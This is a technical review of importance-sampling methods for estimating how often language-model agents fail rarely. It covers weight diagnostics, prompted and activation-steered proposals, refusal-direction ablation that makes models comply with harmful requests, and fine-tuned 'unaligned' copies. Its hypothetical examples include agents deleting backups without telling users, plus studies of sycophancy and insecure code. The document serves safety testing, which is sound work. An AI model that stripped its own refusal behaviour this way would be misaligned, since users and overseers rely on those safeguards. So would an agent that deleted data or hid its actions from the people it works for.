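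Published measurements cover runs too short to test this. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the fine-tuned proposals of Yang and colleagues needed about 350 samples at 10 tokens, 255 at 30 tokens and 1,100 at 50 tokens for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. The researchers suggest that a training penalty applied at every token kept the weights from becoming too uneven. But a c of 0.01 would reduce the effective share only to 61% at 50 tokens, so these results are little evidence about a run of 10,000 tokens.

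### Effective sample size among failures

The effective share of the whole batch can be very low even when the proposal is excellent. Suppose the target fails once in 10,000 runs, and the proposal fails in 99 runs out of 100 while keeping the target's proportions among failures. Each failure has a weight of about 10⁻⁴, and each harmless run has a weight of about 100. The whole-batch share is 1%, yet a single run would give the failure rate with a relative standard error of 10%. The harmless runs lower the share through their large weights but contribute zero to the failure estimate. Sampling from the target gives a whole-batch share of 100% but almost no failures.

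The useful figure includes only the failing runs:

S = (Σ wᵢFᵢ)² / (Σ Fᵢ × Σ wᵢ²Fᵢ)

Yang and colleagues show that for a large sample this equals 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the mismatch among failures from their variance split. If r is again the proposal's failure rate, the split becomes

(relative standard error)² = (1/N) × [ 1/(rS) − 1 ]

N × r × S is therefore an effective number of failures. The tester needs about 100 of them for a 10% error, just as naive Monte Carlo needs about 100 real failures. Long runs also lower S, because failing runs contain hundreds of tokens unrelated to the failure. For the earlier proposal that favoured shell deletions over scripts, the true S is 2%, but two out of three batches of 400 runs would give an estimate of 100% because they contain no script deletion.

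### How many runs are enough

In *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that the number of samples needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log weight over runs of the target. In the log-normal model, D is half the variance of the log weight, so a 1,000-token run needs at least about 150 samples and a 10,000-token run about 5 × 10²¹. Older rules use the variance of the weights instead. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews bounds of this kind, which guarantee accuracy once the number of samples is much larger than a quantity set by the χ² divergence. At 1,000 tokens that quantity is about 22,000, so the variance rule is safe but can call for more samples than necessary.

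For a rare event the average in D covers only the target's failures. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, use an identity that separates this version of D into two parts, so that the required number of runs is roughly

N ≈ (1/r) × e^(D_F)

where D_F is the divergence between the target's and the proposal's distributions over failures. Harmless runs matter only through r.

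This rule works when the log weights cluster around their average and can fail badly otherwise. For the proposal that favours shell commands, r is 0.2 and D_F is about 1.96, so the rule gives 35 runs. That proposal deletes files by script only once in 1,000 runs, so 35 runs would nearly always miss script deletions, which make up half of the target's failure probability.

Beh and colleagues give an exact condition that covers this case. Let w be the weight of a failure drawn at random from the target's own failures. As problems get harder and the number of runs N grows, the estimate converges to the true rate μ if and only if w/(Nμ) goes to zero. This ratio is how much one such failure would add to the estimate, as a fraction of the true rate. A script deletion has a weight of 0.05 and μ is 10⁻⁴, so the ratio is 500/N, and the tester needs many times 500 runs.

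### Warning signs in the sampled weights

A tester knows neither μ nor the target's typical failures, so they have to judge the estimate from the weights in the sample. The estimated variance is a poor guide because it is also an importance-sampling estimate and misses the same rare, heavily weighted runs. Chatterjee and Diaconis show this with 100 tosses of a fair coin, reweighted to a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The example resembles a 100-token text with two choices per token. Their formula gives a required sample size of about 3,700, but the estimated standard deviation was already small at sample sizes where the estimate was still wrong.

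Chatterjee and Diaconis propose dividing the largest weight by the sum of all weights, averaging this ratio over repeated batches, and accepting the sample size once the average falls below a threshold such as 0.01. In the coin example, this test correctly showed that small samples were not enough. For a failure rate, the tester should instead divide the largest weight among failures by the sum of the failures' weights. This ratio can't fall below 0.01 without at least 100 failures. Chatterjee and Diaconis also construct a case where the test fails because the proposal almost never draws an outcome that carries half of the target's probability.

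Another diagnostic fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the upper tails of data, to the largest weights. Its shape parameter k measures how heavy the tail is. As *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) explains, a distribution with shape k has finite moments only up to order 1/k, so the variance is infinite when k is above 0.5. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change k, so the proposal's overall boost to failures doesn't affect it. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) replaces the largest weights with values from the fitted curve and gives these thresholds:

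- below 0.5, the weights have finite variance and the usual error formulas apply;
- from 0.5 to about 0.7, the smoothed estimate still converges at a practical rate;
- above 0.7, both the estimate and its stated error are unreliable.

Small samples need a stricter limit on k. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) gives it as the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S′), where S′ is the number of draws, so the limit is 0.5 for 100 draws and 0.67 for 1,000. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* also recommends computing k for the weights multiplied by the quantity of interest. For a failure rate, that means using the weights of the failures. If only the failures count as draws, 80 of them would put the limit at about 0.47.

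In the log-normal model, a fit to the upper tail would give k of roughly 0.3 at 100 tokens and above 1 at 1,000, although the variance is finite in both cases. This happens because the fit describes the part of the tail that the sample reaches, which is still very heavy at 1,000 tokens.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an effective sample size that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared weights. In the log-normal model at 1,000 tokens, it is 0.7% of the number of samples drawn, compared with 0.005% for the usual version. The 0.7% figure is closer to Chatterjee and Diaconis's result on how many samples are needed.

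### Stop weighting at the first failure

The easiest remedy is to leave the ratios after the failure out of the weight. Once an agent has deleted the database, for example, nothing it writes later can change F. Given the text up to that point, the later ratios average exactly one over the proposal's possible continuations. They add noise to the weight without changing its average, so dropping them never increases the variance. The tester can also end the run there to save computation.

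In a 3,000-token run with s² = 0.01 and a deletion at token 800, this raises the effective share from about 10⁻¹³ to 0.03%. That is still far too low, because 800 tokens of ordinary work precede the deletion.

The tester can stop accumulating the weight early only if the failure can be recognised from the text so far. If the failure is "deletes the backups and doesn't tell the user", the deletion alone doesn't settle it, so the weight must keep accumulating until the agent has reported to the user or the session has ended. A judge designed for complete transcripts also requires the weight to cover the whole session, unless the tester can run it on partial ones.

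A tester can sometimes remove the randomness of the failing step too. To obtain reference values, Yang and colleagues needed the probability that a certain token appears anywhere in a text. They ran the target and summed its probability of writing the token next over all positions where the token had not yet appeared. Every run contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears. The relative standard error was 0.74% for their rarest events in 50-token texts. An agent can delete a file with many different commands, so a tester who used this method with a list of commands would estimate only the probability of the commands on the list.

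### Modify only the decisions that matter

At any token where the proposal is identical to the target, the ratio is exactly one. The tester can therefore run the target for most of the trajectory, switch on the steering or the extra instruction when the agent chooses a risky action, and switch it off afterwards. The next section describes a version of this that Angell and colleagues use within single replies.

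Suppose the tester steers only one tool call of 40 tokens, hard enough that the log ratios have a variance of 0.04 per token among failing runs. The log weight then has a variance of 40 × 0.04 = 1.6, and the effective share is e^(−1.6), or about 20%. That share is the same whether the rest of the run has 500 tokens or 50,000. If the steered call fails one time in five, estimating the target's failure rate with a 10% error takes about 2,400 runs. For a target that fails once in a million runs, naive Monte Carlo would need 100 million runs for the same error. Spreading the same total variance over 10,000 tokens would leave each ratio only about 1.3% away from one, which is probably too weak to cause many failures.

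The rule that switches the steering on may depend only on the text so far, for example on the marker that opens a tool call. When steering ends, the tester has to reprocess the steered tokens without it before the model continues. Inference engines store the activations of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and if the model continued from steered activations, its later probabilities would not be the target's. After reprocessing, the tester can set the ratios outside the steered window to one without computing them, which also keeps numerical differences between engines from affecting the ratios for most of the run.

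Each extra window lowers the share. If the tester steers all 25 of an agent's tool calls, the variance is 40 and the share is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. A better design steers one randomly chosen call in each run. The proposal's probability for a run is then the average of its probabilities under the 25 possible choices, so the tester has to score all 25 calls under both models. If only one particular call can go wrong, the proposal fails in 0.8% of runs instead of 20%, and reaching the 10% error takes about 62,000 runs.

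### When the failure starts many turns earlier

A short window works poorly if the agent prepares the failure long before it acts. Suppose that in 1 in 100,000 runs, the target wrongly notes at its third call that the backup directory holds temporary files. After writing this note, it deletes the directory at call 40 half the time. Without the note, it deletes the directory once in a billion runs. The true failure rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and nearly all the failures follow the note.

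If a tester steers only call 40, many runs will end in a deletion, but in almost all of them the agent never wrote the note. In 10,000 runs there is a 90% chance that no run contains the note, and the estimate will then be about 10⁻⁹, which is 5,000 times too low. The effective sample size and k may still look fine, as with the missed script deletions. If one run does contain the note and ends in a deletion, its weight is at least 0.5, and the estimate is at least ten times too high.

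Steering the third call instead solves the problem in this example. If the proposal writes the note in 20% of runs and the target takes over afterwards, 10% of runs end in deletion, each with a weight of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Finding the right call is difficult. One way is to restart the target several times from successive points in a failing transcript and look for where failures become common, but this requires a snapshot of the environment at each point. For agents that reason before acting, failures may become common during the reasoning, before the tool call begins.

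Some failures have no such point. An agent may drift gradually over 30 calls, with each step making the next slightly more likely. To sample this route more often, the proposal has to change the model over most of the run. The tester then has to choose between steering for that long, which makes the weights vary too much, and steering only within a short window, which misses the route.

### Per-decision weights

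Researchers in reinforcement learning face the same products of ratios in off-policy evaluation, where they estimate how well one decision rule would perform from records of another. Per-decision weights are a common remedy. If an agent receives a reward or penalty Rₜ after step t, the estimate for one run is

Σₜ w₁..ₜ × Rₜ

where w₁..ₜ is the product of the ratios up to step t only, since later decisions cannot affect an earlier reward.

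For a yes-or-no failure, Rₜ is 1 at the step where the failure first happens and 0 elsewhere, so per-decision weighting is the same as stopping at the first failure. The two differ when harm accumulates, for instance when an agent may send several unauthorised emails in one run. Per-decision weighting then multiplies only the ratios up to the step where each email is sent, so early emails have fewer ratios in their weights. This estimates the expected number of unauthorised emails, which is at least as large as the probability of sending any and is therefore an upper bound on the failure rate.

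Per-decision weights still multiply all the ratios before the harm. Some reinforcement-learning methods shorten this product further by weighting the state the system has reached instead of the path it took. This helps in a game where many sequences of moves lead to the same position. But a language-model agent conditions on its whole transcript, so two runs with different wording are in different states, and weighting by state helps little.

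### Self-normalised weights

The plain estimator divides the sum of the failing weights by N. The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of all weights:

self-normalised estimate of μ = Σ wᵢFᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Self-normalized importance sampling is useful when the tester knows the probabilities only up to a constant, because the constant cancels. Its result always lies between 0 and 1, which can make a bad estimate look reasonable.

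The self-normalised estimate works poorly for rare failures because its denominator includes the weights of harmless runs, which the plain estimate leaves out. With the ideal proposal, where every run fails and has weight μ, the plain estimate is exact, but the self-normalised estimate is Nμ/(Nμ) = 1, whatever the true rate. Under the best possible proposal for the self-normalised estimator, half the runs are harmless, and the relative standard error is about 2/√N for small μ. That error would be acceptable, but achieving it requires the proposal to reproduce the target's harmless behaviour as faithfully as its failures.

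Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that with too few samples, the self-normalised estimate of a rare event's probability can equal 1. In the log-normal model with 10,000 tokens, their construction gives an event that occurs in about 2% of the target's runs. With 10,000 samples from the proposal, the event almost certainly occurs in every sampled run, which makes the estimate exactly 1.

The original and steered models both assign normalized probabilities to their tokens, so a tester who can read them has no unknown constant to cancel and can use the plain estimator. The average weight is still a useful check when the steering covers only a short window. In the 40-token example, if the weights of harmless runs have a similar spread, the average over 2,400 runs should be within about 0.1 of one. A value well outside that range suggests a scoring error, such as steered activations left in the engine's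 cache.

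## Making the model fail more often with prompts and activation steering

The simplest proposal keeps the target's weights and adds an instruction to the prompt, like the line that told the shell agent to finish as fast as possible. The tester again computes the probability of every response with and without the instruction.

Researchers have published very little about prompted proposals. Angell and colleagues name prompting as one way to build an unsafe copy of a model, but they test only steering. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (McAllister Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) suggests using a modified prompt in a different method, Markov chain Monte Carlo. Their version takes a complete text, cuts it at a random point, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours the rare behaviour. Any model can write the new ending as long as the rule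 corrects for the difference between that model's probabilities and the original model's. The correction uses the same ratio as an importance weight, so it has the same weakness when the prompt changes what the model writes.

### When the instruction appears in the output

Models often mention their instructions. An agent with the extra line may write in its reasoning that it has to work fast and will skip the check, and then delete the backups. The target's prompt has no such line, so the target would almost never write that sentence. Suppose the sentence has 12 tokens, each 12 times less likely under the target. Its log-probability is about 30 lower under the target, which multiplies the run's weight by about 10⁻¹³. The run ends in a real deletion but adds almost nothing to the estimate.

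A weight near zero is correct here, because the target almost never uses those words when it fails. But the run still counts towards N, the total number of runs. Suppose the target deletes the backups once in 100,000 runs. The proposal deletes them in 30% of runs and mentions its instruction in 80% of runs, whether or not it deletes anything. In 1,000 runs, it deletes the backups 300 times, 60 of them without mentioning the instruction. If those 60 runs each have a weight of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, the estimate is 60 × 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ / 1,000, or about 10⁻⁵, which matches the target's failure rate.

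Discarding the 800 runs that mention the instruction and dividing by 200 makes the estimate five times too high. This creates a new proposal that never produces texts mentioning the instruction. Every remaining text is five times more likely under the new proposal, so its weight would have to be five times smaller.

A stronger instruction can also require more runs, because the agent may mention it in more of its failures. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to r × S, where r is the proposal's failure rate and S is the effective share among its failures. In the example, r × S is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and reaching a 10% error takes about 1,600 runs. If a stronger instruction made the agent fail in 90% of runs but 99% of those failures mentioned it, r × S would be 0.009, and the same precision would take about 11,000 runs.

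Listing the tokens with the lowest target-to-proposal ratios in the failing runs shows quickly whether this is happening. No published experiment compares ways of reducing it, but the arithmetic suggests some:

- Use a reason that the target sometimes gives itself. A remark that the disk is nearly full may cost a few units of log-probability, while a reference to an order the target never received can cost 30.
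- Take text away instead of adding it. If the deployed system prompt contains a warning about backups, the proposal's prompt can omit it, which leaves nothing to quote. The target may mention the warning where the proposal does not, but it will do so mostly in harmless runs, which don't enter the estimate.
- Put the extra line only in the prompt for the risky call. Every other call then has the same prompt under both models, so its ratios are exactly one.

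The last option is the prompted version of the short steering window described earlier. It is easier to build because each call has its own prompt, so the tester only has to change one string in the scaffold.

### Steering the activations

Activation steering doesn't change the prompt, so there is no instruction for the model to quote. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Steering changes these numbers, or activations, during generation. Angell and colleagues compute the change as a difference in means, which is the average activation over examples that have some property minus the average over examples that lack it.

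For harmful requests they use the refusal direction, which they find with the 2024 method of Arditi and colleagues. They record the target model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the template tokens between the user's message and the reply. This gives one candidate direction for each of those tokens at each of roughly the first 80% of layers. They use 32 more instructions of each kind to choose among the candidates. Removing the chosen direction should make the model comply with harmful requests while hardly changing its output on harmless ones, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

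If h is the activation vector and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length one, the steered activation is

h′ = h − λ (r · h) r

where λ is the steering strength, between 0 and 1. The formula shrinks the part of h that points along r and leaves the rest as it was. If that part has size 8 and λ is 0.25, its new size is 6. At λ = 1 the direction disappears completely. Angell and colleagues apply this at every layer and every token, and they often use a λ below 1, because a stronger change makes harmful replies more common but also moves the rest of the text further from what the target would write.

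Building the refusal direction doesn't require any harmful replies, only instructions that normally lead to refusals. Other kinds of failure do need examples. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, Angell and colleagues use persona vectors, a method by Chen and colleagues. They run the target with system prompts that encourage the trait and with ordinary ones. A judge model scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. They keep coherent responses that show the trait when the prompt encouraged it, and coherent responses that don't when it didn't. Averaging over the response tokens and subtracting gives one vector v for each layer, which they add during generation:

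h′ = h + λv

Here λ can be any number from zero upwards. They also search for the best layer.

Strong steering may make a model write garbled text, which the target would also almost never produce. In the trait tests, a response counts as a failure only if the judge gives it at least 50 for both the trait and coherence. Milder steering still changes the wording a little throughout the reply. Steering therefore tends to reduce a run's weight gradually over many tokens, whereas one sentence from a prompted model can remove nearly all of it.

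### Mixing and switching

Angell and colleagues use two refinements to keep the steered model closer to the target. The first mixes the two models' probabilities at every token:

q_mix(x) = (1 − α) q(x) + α p(x)

where x is a possible next token, q is the steered model, p is the target, and α is between 0 and 1. Any α above zero guarantees that the proposal can produce every token the target can. It also keeps each token's ratio p/q_mix below 1/α.

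Mixing helps with long texts because it reduces small log ratios by a larger factor than large ones. Suppose that at the decisive token the target chooses the dangerous option with probability 0.001 and the steered model with probability 0.2. With α = 0.5, the mixture chooses it with probability 0.1005, which keeps half of the increase. At the other tokens, the mixture halves the small log ratios and so divides their variance by four. In the log-normal example with 1,000 tokens and a variance of 0.01 per token, the effective share rises from 0.005% to about 8%.

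Compared with full steering, the mixture lowers the failure rate more when a failure needs several unusual choices in a row. If a failure needs three such choices, and each is half as likely under the mixture as under full steering, the mixture fails about one-eighth as often. Both models must also process every token, which roughly doubles the computation needed for generation, but the tester gets the target's log-probabilities during the run.

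The weight limit of 1/α applies to each token separately, so over 100 tokens with α = 0.5, a trajectory's weight could in principle reach 2¹⁰⁰. Mixing whole trajectories gives a much stronger guarantee, as a later section explains.

Mixing does not stop the proposal from writing things the target would never write, but capping how much more likely the proposal can make each token would. A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026) proposed forbidding the sampled model from making any token more than, say, twice as likely as a trusted model makes it, and redistributing the excess probability among the other tokens. In importance sampling, the trusted model would be the target. A 12-token sentence would then be at most 4,096 times as likely as under the target, so an agent would almost never quote an instruction that the target has not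 seen.

The same limit also restricts how much the failure rate can rise. Raising it from 10⁻⁶ to 0.2 requires a factor of 200,000, which takes at least 18 tokens at a limit of two per token. The commenter also suggested a limit for the whole run, after which the target takes over. If that limit is 10⁶, no run can have a weight below 10⁻⁶. Nobody has reported a test of this for estimating failure rates.

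Angell and colleagues' other refinement is to steer only the first t tokens of a reply and let the target write the rest:

q_switch(x₁…x_T) = q(x₁…x_t) × p(x_{t+1}…x_T | x₁…x_t)

As with the short steering window, the weight includes only the steered tokens' ratios. Switching works well for refusals because a chat model's first few words often show whether it will comply. An agent may not make its dangerous choice until its fortieth call, so a tester would have to steer there instead of at the start.

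### Choosing the settings by cross-entropy

The steering strength λ, the mixing share α and the switching point t all affect how often the proposal fails and how uneven its weights are. Angell and colleagues choose these settings, φ = (λ, α, t), jointly, using a version of the cross-entropy method, which O'Kelly and colleagues used for simulated traffic. They look for the proposal q_φ closest to the ideal one, which is the target conditional on failing. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the ideal proposal's texts. Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the average log-probability of the target's own failures under q_φ.

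The tester has no sample of the target's failures, so a pilot run has to supply them. Angell and colleagues draw k pilot samples, picking a random φ for each one, and reweight the failures among them. They then choose the settings with the lowest value of

loss(φ) = −(1/k) Σ wᵢ Fᵢ log q_φ(xᵢ)

where Fᵢ is 1 if sample i is a failure and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is its importance weight against the randomised proposal that drew it. Harmless samples contribute nothing, so only the failures need scoring. The search is also cheap because evaluating a new φ needs no new samples. One pass through the target and one through the steered model at each strength supply all the token probabilities, and the tester can combine these for any α and t. A grid with five values of each setting has 125 combinations but needs only six passes per failure.

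Choosing the settings with the lowest loss does not quite minimise the variance of the estimate, although Angell and colleagues describe it that way. The exponential of the divergence is the approximate number of runs that Beh and colleagues' identity gives, and this number was far too low for the proposal that favoured shell deletions over scripts. The chosen settings can therefore still have a high variance if some failures have unusually large weights.

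The pilot can also lead the search to poor settings. Suppose a pilot, like that lopsided proposal, produces 80 shell deletions, each with a weight of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, and one script deletion with a weight of 0.05. The script deletion makes up 71% of the total weight, so the chosen settings depend mostly on one transcript. If the pilot contains no script deletion, the search optimises only for shell deletions.

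### How accurate the steered estimates were

Angell and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that tests whether models help with such requests. They used the requests as written, with no jailbreak text. The benchmark's judge model scored each reply between 0 and 1, and replies that scored at least 0.75 counted as failures.

They first drew 10,000 replies from each unmodified model for each request. The table compares the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply with the share for which the model's single most likely reply was harmful.

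| Model | Harmful in one most-likely reply | Harmful at least once in 10,000 | Approximate number of the 313 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 311 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 232 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 200 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 85 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 56 |

The researchers chose the proposal's settings on 10% of the requests, about 31, and used the same settings for every request. Each model then produced 1,000 steered replies per request. The researchers compared the weighted estimates with reference failure rates from 10,000 ordinary replies, and the two were close for most requests. For a given number of samples, the weighted estimate was closer to the reference than ordinary counting was. For all five models, the selected settings also gave a smaller squared error with 500 samples than any fixed steering strength they tried.

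Their main result is that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, with 500 or 1,000 weighted replies instead of 10,000 ordinary ones. This count leaves out the pilot, which adds little computation per request when 313 requests share it. A tester who wants one agent's failure rate on one task would have to run the whole pilot for that single estimate.

The references limit what the comparison can show. With 10,000 replies, the lowest reference rate above zero is 10⁻⁴, or one harmful reply. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with a true rate from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. When the reference rate is this low, an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without the comparison revealing it.

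Angell and colleagues also left out requests whose reference was zero, because zero has no logarithm to compare. This is reasonable, but it means nobody checked the estimates for the rarest failures. It also distorts the remaining comparisons. A request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ has about a one-in-ten chance of producing any harmful reply in 10,000, and if it does, its reference is at least ten times too high. An accurate weighted estimate would then look too low. Some of the reported probabilities are far outside the tested range. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻¹², with no reference to check it against. The paper uses such estimates to study rewordings and forecast risk on new requests, which a later section covers.

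The sycophancy and hallucination tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait, such as one about the mating habits of an octopus that lives in trees. The weighted estimates were at least as accurate as those from ordinary sampling at every sample size, and the advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer in these models. Twenty questions designed to bring out a trait are a small and favourable sample. Angell and colleagues chose them because failures on typical questions would be too rare for them to compute a reference value.

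Two other restrictions matter for agents. The tests covered only single replies without reasoning, and steering requires the model's weights, which outside testers don't have for most commercial models.

### Other tests of steering and cross-entropy selection

Later studies show how much the results depend on the proposal's settings. Pernice and Aranguri tried importance sampling on Qwen 3 4B, using a copy of the model with the refusal direction entirely removed, which corresponds to λ = 1 with no mixing or switching. Among harmful requests that the original model never complied with in 100 attempts, they tested whether each method could separate those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never would.

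Importance sampling did worse at this than their own method, which blends the two models in different proportions, measures compliance where it is common, and extrapolates to the original model. Their method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs. The comparison is a little unfair to importance sampling, since Angell and colleagues had found that untuned steering strengths gave larger errors than tuned ones. The comparison also tested only how well the methods sorted the requests into two groups, which does not require an accurate probability.

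Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, applied cross-entropy selection to a different family of proposals. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code, then made insecure code common again by reversing the change fine-tuning had made to the token probabilities. The stronger the reversal, the more often the model wrote insecure code. They used a labelled pilot and the cross-entropy criterion to choose the strength, then computed the weighted estimate from 1,024 runs at that strength. They compared this estimate with direct counts of at least five failures, and some of the true rates were below 10⁻⁴.

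On 29 cases where the model had to complete a single expression, such as a comparison of two secret tokens, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.19. Nearly all failures in these cases took one form. On 12 cases where it had to write whole function bodies, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.42. In seven of these 12, the proposal's failures included at least 90% of the target's failing programs, and the estimates were 0.70 to 1.55 times the direct count. In two others, the proposal produced none of the target's failing programs, and the estimates were 0.39 and 0.016 times the direct count.

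Choosing the settings also took many labelled runs. Including its pilots, the method used three to four times as many as Reichherzer and colleagues' own approach, which finds its measuring point without labels and extrapolates from there. Smaller pilots needed fewer labels, but pilots that were too small missed some forms of failure. Reichherzer and colleagues note that a steered proposal with mixing and switching might cover more of the failures than the one they used.

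Yang and colleagues tested whether cross-entropy could find the steering vector itself, not just tune its strength. They searched for a single vector, with hundreds of components, that is added after every layer of a small GPT-2 model. For 50-token texts in which a rare word had to appear, this search gave no measurable gain over ordinary sampling. Training the same kind of vector by gradient descent worked better, though not as well as the fine-tuned models described in the next section. This result doesn't contradict Angell and colleagues, because searching over three settings is a much easier problem. It suggests that a tester should get the direction from examples or training and use cross-entropy only for the last few choices.

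### Choosing between a prompt and steering

The tester's access to the model often determines whether they use prompts or steering. A prompted proposal requires only the probabilities the model gives a known text under two different prompts, so a tester can use one without the weights if the interface provides those probabilities. Steering requires the weights and an inference engine that lets the tester change activations during generation.

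If the tester can use either a prompt or activation steering, the choice then depends on the kind of failure. The refusal direction is a natural choice if the agent fails by carrying out a harmful request that it normally declines. It is unlikely to help with an agent that deletes a database by mistake while trying to do its job, because that failure doesn't involve refusal. A prompt can describe such a situation directly, while a steering vector for it requires examples of the mistake, which the tester can collect with a prompt.

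This suggests combining prompts and steering, much as the persona-vector recipe does. The tester runs the agent with an extra instruction, keeps transcripts in which it fails and comparable ones in which it doesn't, and removes the instruction from all of them. The tester then steers along the difference between the two groups' average activations just before the risky tool call. The steered agent never receives the instruction, so it can't quote it. But if the failing transcripts mention the instruction, the vector may partly represent having been told to fail, so those transcripts are best left out.

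A pilot can then compare the candidates. Cross-entropy selection works for any proposal whose probabilities the tester can compute, so one search can include different prompts and different steering strengths. The tester scores each failing pilot transcript under every candidate and picks the candidate with the lowest loss. More simply, the tester can run each candidate a few hundred times and compare r × S. A steered agent that fails in 5% of runs with an effective share of 50% scores 0.025, while the prompted agent from the earlier example scores 0.06, so the prompt would need fewer than half as many runs. Both measures depend on the failures the pilot produced, so they miss any way of failing that no candidate reached.

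No study published by early October 2026 appears to have used a prompted or steered proposal to estimate how often a tool-using agent fails. Reichherzer and colleagues studied programs that were each generated in a single completion. Pernice and Aranguri expect their extrapolation to work for multi-turn tests too, but haven't tried it. In the meantime, a tester can check a proposal on a task where the agent fails often enough for failures to be counted directly, for instance once in 500 runs. Five thousand ordinary runs would give about ten failures, and so an estimate of the failure rate with a relative error of about 30%. That is accurate enough to show when the proposal's estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

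## Training a proposal model by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, which changes its weights. A steering direction changes the activations in much the same way at every token, whereas the effect of fine-tuning can vary with context. This gives the tester more freedom to make a failure likely without changing other text. The fine-tuned copy's token probabilities are still known, so the tester computes importance weights as before.

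### Why examples of failure make a poor training set

One way to fine-tune a proposal is to train a copy of the target to make transcripts of the target's failures more likely. This would work with a large random sample of those failures, because it would apply the cross-entropy criterion directly, but such a sample is hard to collect when failures are rare. A target that fails once in a million runs produces about ten failures in ten million runs. A tester who ran the target enough times to collect 1,000 failures would already know the failure rate to within about 3% and wouldn't need a proposal.

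A copy fine-tuned on only a few failure transcripts can memorise them. Suppose ten transcripts account for 1% of the target's failure probability, and after training the copy writes one of the ten in 90% of its runs. Those runs contribute only 1% of the true rate to the estimate. The other 99% has to come from failures that the copy now rarely writes, so most estimates will be about 100 times too low. Transcripts from a prompted model are easier to collect, but they may not contain the different kinds of failure in the proportions that the target produces them.

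Yang and colleagues repeatedly drew sequences from the current copy, kept those that scored closest to the event, and trained the copy to make them more likely. The copy concentrated on the sequences it had seen, and the estimates came out far too low. When the researchers instead weighted the kept sequences by their importance weights, as classical cross-entropy does, the copy hardly changed. After 300 rounds of 128 sequences, it produced an event of probability 6 × 10⁻⁴ only 1.6 times as often as the target did, and two rarer events appeared once each in 64,000 samples.

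### How Iterative Unalignment works

Yang and colleagues' own method, Iterative Unalignment, needs no examples of failure. It trains the copy on a score that rises as failure becomes more likely, minus a penalty for moving away from the target. The score is called the surrogate. The copy starts out identical to the target, and each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw 128 sequences from the current copy.
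2. Compute the surrogate S and the penalty R for each sequence.
3. Change the copy's weights slightly to increase the average of S − λR, where λ is the strength of the penalty.
4. Count the failures among the 128 sequences, measure how uneven their importance weights are, and adjust λ.

After 300 steps, the tester freezes the copy, samples new sequences from it and computes the ordinary weighted estimate. The tester leaves the 38,400 training sequences out of this estimate because the copy changed in response to them.

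The weight changes use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two much thinner matrices to each original weight matrix and trains only the thin ones. Yang and colleagues used thin matrices of rank 16. Training all the weights gave similar results in preliminary tests but took more compute.

### Choosing a surrogate that covers every route

Training needs a surrogate score because a yes-or-no event provides almost no training signal when nearly every sampled sequence is harmless. The best possible score would be the probability that the text so far will end in failure. Computing it means summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token continuations. Before the first token, this score equals μ, the failure rate that the tester wants to estimate.

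Yang and colleagues mostly tested events in which a chosen token v appears anywhere in a text of L tokens. Their surrogate for these events is the average log-probability of that token over all positions:

S(y) = (1/L) × Σ log q(v | text before position ℓ), summed over ℓ = 1 … L

Every sequence contributes to this score, including those in which v never appears. Raising v's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ changes the score as much as raising it from 0.01 to 0.1, so training makes progress long before the first failure is sampled.

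The surrogate only guides training. The final estimate still counts only sequences in which the yes-or-no event occurs, so a surrogate can favour harmless sequences without biasing the estimate. Yang and colleagues conclude that a surrogate should give high scores to every way the event can happen, even if it also gives high scores to many harmless sequences.

In the earlier file-deletion example, a surrogate that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too broad. The target deletes files in one run out of 10,000, half the time by shell command and half the time by script. Suppose fine-tuning on a broad surrogate produces a copy that attempts a deletion in every run but succeeds in only one run out of 20, with both methods made more frequent by the same factor. Estimating the deletion rate with a 10% relative standard error then takes 1,900 runs. If a narrow surrogate instead produces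 a copy that deletes files by shell command in 20% of runs but by script only at the original rate, the same precision takes about 500,000 runs, half as many as naive Monte Carlo.

Two experiments show that a proposal trained for one event gives worse estimates for others. Yang and colleagues trained one copy to produce the word "connect" and also used it to estimate four other events, some of which accepted other words and some of which required additional ones. The error was smallest for the original event and grew as the event became broader or narrower. Liu and colleagues tested the steering method of Angell and colleagues on a small model that wrote toxic stories. They tuned the proposal for stories above a toxicity score of 5, then reused its samples for stories above 3. The average error rose from 3% to 58%, and the estimate for the broader event was too low. A tester who broadens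 the definition of a failure should therefore build a new proposal.

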